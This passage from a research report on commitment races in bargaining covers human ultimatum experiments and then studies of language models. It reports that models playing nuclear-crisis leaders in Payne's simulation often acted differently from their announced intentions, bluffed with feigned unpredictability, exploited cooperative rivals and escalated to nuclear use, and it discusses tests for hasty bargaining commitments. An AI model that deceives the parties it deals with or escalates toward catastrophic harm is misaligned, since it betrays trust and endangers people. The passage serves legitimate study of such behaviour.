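| 70 | 68% | 48 | 71% |
| 75 | 65% | 49 | 67% |
| 80 | 30% | 24 | 62.5% |

For demands up to 75, the responders as a group came close to Samin's policy without having heard of it. They probably didn't randomise, since some may have been more willing than others to give in. Poulsen and Roos attribute the refusals to fairness and reciprocity.

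These responders saw the demand and stood firm anyway, as an updateless agent might. But proposers couldn't tell in advance who would stand firm, and they still demanded 60 points on average. They usually demanded 50 from a responder who visibly refused to look. In this game, visibly refusing to look therefore deterred proposers better than firmness they could discover only by testing it.

Responders who refused to look did worse than those who looked when proposers didn't know about the refusal. In the second version, proposers demanded about 60 points on average, and responders who hadn't looked demanded about 49. Those responders averaged only 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for responders who looked. Going by these averages, refusing to look would be worthwhile if proposers noticed it about half the time. In Chicken, a target's refusal had to be noticed about 95% of the time, because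 a crash is far worse than yielding, whereas the worst outcome in Copenhagen was a round with no points.

The experiment removed several other dangers of a race. Only one side could refuse to look, and the computer guaranteed that the refusal was real. Proposers learned of the refusal before making their demands, so none could already be committed to one. An equal split was also an obvious agreement. The results therefore support a target's refusal to look under these favorable conditions, but they don't show what happens when a threatener refuses, or when both sides do. The experiment also didn't require anyone to believe anything false.

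AI systems might refuse only some of the information about a rival. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent worried about exploitation might set its demands using only coarse facts about its rival, such as whether the rival uses safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) at all, and ignore the details that the rival could most easily use to manipulate it. This is a conjecture, and the Copenhagen experiment let people choose only whether to see the demand.

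### Do people's early commitments collide?

When Schelling's letters cross, both sides have bound themselves and there is no sale. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which people could make the same mistake. The 288 participants, all students in Jena, divided €12 in pairs. A proposer offered a division, and a responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

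Some participants played this basic game. In a one-sided version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share and could not lower it afterwards. In a simultaneous version, both players committed to minimums at the same time, and no deal was possible if the minimums added up to more than €12. Everyone played 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice.

If both players care only about money, a responder who can commit should insist on €10. The proposer then gets €2 with or without a deal, so has no reason to refuse. The responder should also insist on €10 in the simultaneous version, because the proposer does best not to commit. A proposer who waits can offer what the responder insists on and keep the rest, while one who has already committed may make a deal impossible. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's consequentialists give way to commitments they have learned about.

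People behaved quite differently. No responder insisted on €10, and most asked for about half. In the simultaneous version, proposers committed too. By the last rounds, almost every commitment on either side was €5 or €6, and commitments hardly ever clashed. By then, nearly all pairs in both commitment versions reached a deal, while about a quarter of pairs in the basic game still did not.

In the commitment versions, the share of pairs that agreed rose by one to two percentage points per round. At a steady rate, that would add up to 15 to 30 points over the session, so deals must have failed fairly often at the start. Agreement seems to have risen faster in the simultaneous version, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

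Commitment helped responders without hurting proposers much. By the final round, responders earned over €2 more in both commitment versions than in the basic game, while proposers earned about the same in all three versions. As in Copenhagen, most of the gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

Letting both sides commit also made responders slightly less demanding, lowering their commitments by about €0.34 compared with the one-sided version. In the models of Chicken, by contrast, giving both drivers the chance to commit raised the risk of a crash.

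One explanation is that people punish aggressive commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen use a simple model of reciprocity to show how this could work. Suppose a responder insists on *c* euros, more than half the total, and the proposer resents this enough to count each euro the responder gets as a loss of *θ* euros. A deal is then worth 12 − *c* − *θc* to the proposer, and no deal is worth 2. The proposer therefore prefers no deal if *c* is above 10/(1 + *θ*). A proposer who feels no resentment accepts any demand up to €10. If *θ* is 2/3, the limit is €6, so the responder does best to ask for exactly half.

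Chlaß and Miettinen also find support for a related explanation, in which people care about having equal opportunities as well as equal money. Under either explanation, the responder holds back because she is not dealing with a pure consequentialist. Kokotajlo's agents have a *θ* of zero, and an AI system that expected its rivals to be like them would lack this reason to moderate its demands.

The players also had more than one fair way to divide the money. Splitting the whole €12 equally gives each player €6. But the proposer gets €2 even without a deal, so splitting only the €10 that a deal adds gives the proposer €7 and the responder €5. If the proposer holds out for €7 and the responder for €6, their commitments add up to €13 and are incompatible. This is a small version of the war Kokotajlo describes between two AI systems with different standards of fairness. By the last rounds, nearly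 all the students had settled on compatible commitments. But by then they had practised with up to 15 other partners, and a failed deal had never cost them more than a few euros. Two AI systems that meet once to bargain over something very valuable would not have that practice.

People also may not adjust their commitments when they can see a rival's. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024) in which responders chose a minimum share and how much it would cost them to back down. Proposers conceded more when backing down was costly enough to make the commitment credible. But responders made much the same commitments whether or not they first learned the proposer's commitment. Letting agents see each other's commitments may therefore be less useful than the theory suggests, at least for people.

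### How language models handle threats

AI models have shown much less restraint than the students, though in a very different setting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

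On each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models acted at the same time and could choose anything from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent action, and only that model knew this was an accident.

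| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Turns that treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Actions that matched the announced intention | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

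In about 650 choices, no model used any of the eight options for making concessions. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to its starting position, which happened 45 times. Models that were losing sometimes reduced their level of violence. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

Threats seldom made a rival back down. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, anything from an alert to an attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. When the action involved tactical nuclear weapons or worse, the other side de-escalated 18% of the time. The threats that worked came mostly from models that had already shown they would follow through.

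At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels, it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Its opponents had a record of this but didn't adjust.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In games without a deadline, it reliably announced that it would show restraint and then did so. Its rivals came to rely on this and exploited it, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. Alice has the same problem when Bob knows that she swerves for anyone who dares.

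GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of them, it held back for most of the game and then launched a large nuclear strike just before time ran out. An accident turned that strike into all-out nuclear war, as also happened in another of its games. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. Payne takes the change in GPT-5.2 as a sign that deadlines can overcome a model's trained restraint, but notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. A deadline also differs from a commitment race, because GPT-5.2 was taking a last chance to avoid defeat, whereas an agent in a race is trying to act before the other side does.

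Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. GPT-5.2 also found its copy credible, but that game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games in different scenarios, so they are weak evidence about credibility in general. They fit the simpler idea that it matters what an agent is credibly expected to do.

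Payne describes earlier work with Alloui-Cros (2025) that also found differences between language models, across a much larger set of nearly 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous for them. Whether models from different companies would crash in a commitment race may therefore depend on which models meet.

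The simulation shows how models use threats and reputations, but it gives less evidence about binding commitments, because the models had no way to make any. Whatever a model announced, it could still do anything that turn or later. The simulation therefore can't show whether a model would have wanted to bind itself, or whether a rival would have backed down on seeing it do so.

Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control over whether to carry them out. This supports Kokotajlo's view that software will be able to make credible threats more easily, at least when the audience is human.

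### Did any model deceive itself?

Some of the models' written reasoning sounds like Kahn's driver. Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Taken literally, this describes a bluff in which Gemini presents itself as reckless while calculating carefully, so it is not evidence that Gemini had distorted its own beliefs.

The instructions also encouraged such remarks by describing one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Claude made similar comments when it played that leader. GPT-5.2 played the same leader in some games and never treated unpredictability as a strategy, so the instructions don't explain the differences between models. But the instructions do make it hard to tell how often a model would think of the tactic unprompted.

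The forecasts are better evidence about beliefs, because Payne could compare them with what the rivals then did. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression by 43 points on average. Gemini overestimated it by 55, and Claude was almost exactly right on average.

In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 predicted restraint from its rivals, showed restraint itself and lost. This suggests that it wasn't using wishful thinking to gain leverage, because that optimism should have made it bolder, like a driver who is sure that the other will swerve. Payne suggests that it was projecting its own caution onto its rivals. Gemini's errors look more like fear, and it was often aggressive, but we can't tell from its forecasts whether fear caused the aggression.

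The forecasts were also private, so the models had nothing to gain by distorting them. A better test would show the forecasts to the rival in some games and hide them in others. If a model forecast a higher chance of winning when its rival could see the forecast, it might have distorted its belief or only misreported it. Researchers could then check whether the model also acted on the higher forecast when backing down would have been better.

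Even a sincere statement may have little effect on what a model does. In its game against itself, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but it forecast something milder and suffered a devastating strike. Both models noticed the danger and failed to act on it. A false belief could have led to the same result by keeping them from noticing the danger.

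### Do models think before they bind themselves?

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing for cases where an AI model makes or recommends a commitment that would needlessly rule out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Such commitments are close to the hasty ones that Soto fears young AI systems will make.

DiGiovanni's agenda for this work lists several ways a model might fail. It might endorse such a commitment, fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, misunderstand what an SPI is, or be overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The failure most like a commitment race is poor deliberation, where a model facing a high-stakes decision commits without first looking into safer arrangements, even though it has the time and tools to do so.

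Suppose a company asks a model to write instructions for an AI agent that will bargain over a resource, and the model tells the agent to demand 60% whatever happens. If the model never considered what the agent should do if the other side made the same demand, it failed to deliberate. If it considered a fallback but rejected it because a rival might exploit the fallback, it is much less clear that the model failed, since that worry is sometimes justified.

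The tests therefore look for mistakes that nobody could reasonably defend. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) roughly describes what should count as such a mistake and sets out a method and next steps. The narrow focus is also meant to avoid changing how models bargain in general, since that could have harmful side effects. But a model could pass every such test and still rush to commit for reasons that experts consider debatable.

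This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models are willing to make such commitments, and says that a staff shortage is holding back the wider project. Because the tests search for clear examples, they can show that a model can make a mistake, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

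The tests also include cases where the user explicitly asks for the commitment. A model that complies may just be following instructions. That could still lead to a clash if two users gave their systems the same instruction, and developers would then need to teach the model to warn its user. A model inclined to commit even without being asked would instead need a different way of reasoning about bargaining.

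More time to think helps only if a model can understand the alternatives. DiGiovanni's informal impression in April 2026 was that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they could help with some tasks. Models have improved since then. The Center plans to test whether models make better decisions when given reading material on SPIs.

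People have sometimes found such alternatives without any theory. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. Both resemble SPIs in replacing a destructive contest with a less harmful one, although DiGiovanni cautions that they also differ in important ways.

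The Center wants to make later tests more realistic by moving from conversations to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to simulated worlds, including the one Payne built. Researchers have so far studied how models reason about commitments separately from how they behave under threat, and these tests could combine the two. To test a commitment race, though, the simulation would also need to let models bind themselves.

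### Models' views on decision theory

A model's decision theory might affect whether it commits early. DiGiovanni cites research by Cooper and co-authors for the claim that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. If so, an AI system could keep a poor view it picked up by accident in training, even after further thought, and might pass it on to systems it helps build. DiGiovanni asks whether future AIs' incentives to use SPIs could depend in this way on the attitudes of earlier AIs and people.

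The experiment with Kimi K2.6 showed that training can change which decision theory a model endorses. But whether a model endorses updateless decision theory may not predict whether it backs down once a rival has committed.

None of these experiments put an updateless agent into a commitment race. DiGiovanni's agenda counts resolving to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, so the Center's tests could in principle catch a model that adopted the theory too hastily. To find out whether a model is updateless, researchers would have to compare its choices across many versions of the same game. In Chicken, they could ask it for a policy in advance, then show it that its rival has already thrown out the steering wheel, and see whether it keeps to the policy.

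Researchers would also need to check that the model correctly reports that the other car can't turn. Otherwise it may be driving on because of a false belief or ignorance rather than its policy. They could then have models of each kind play against one another, with binding commitments and rivals that may already have committed, and count the crashes.
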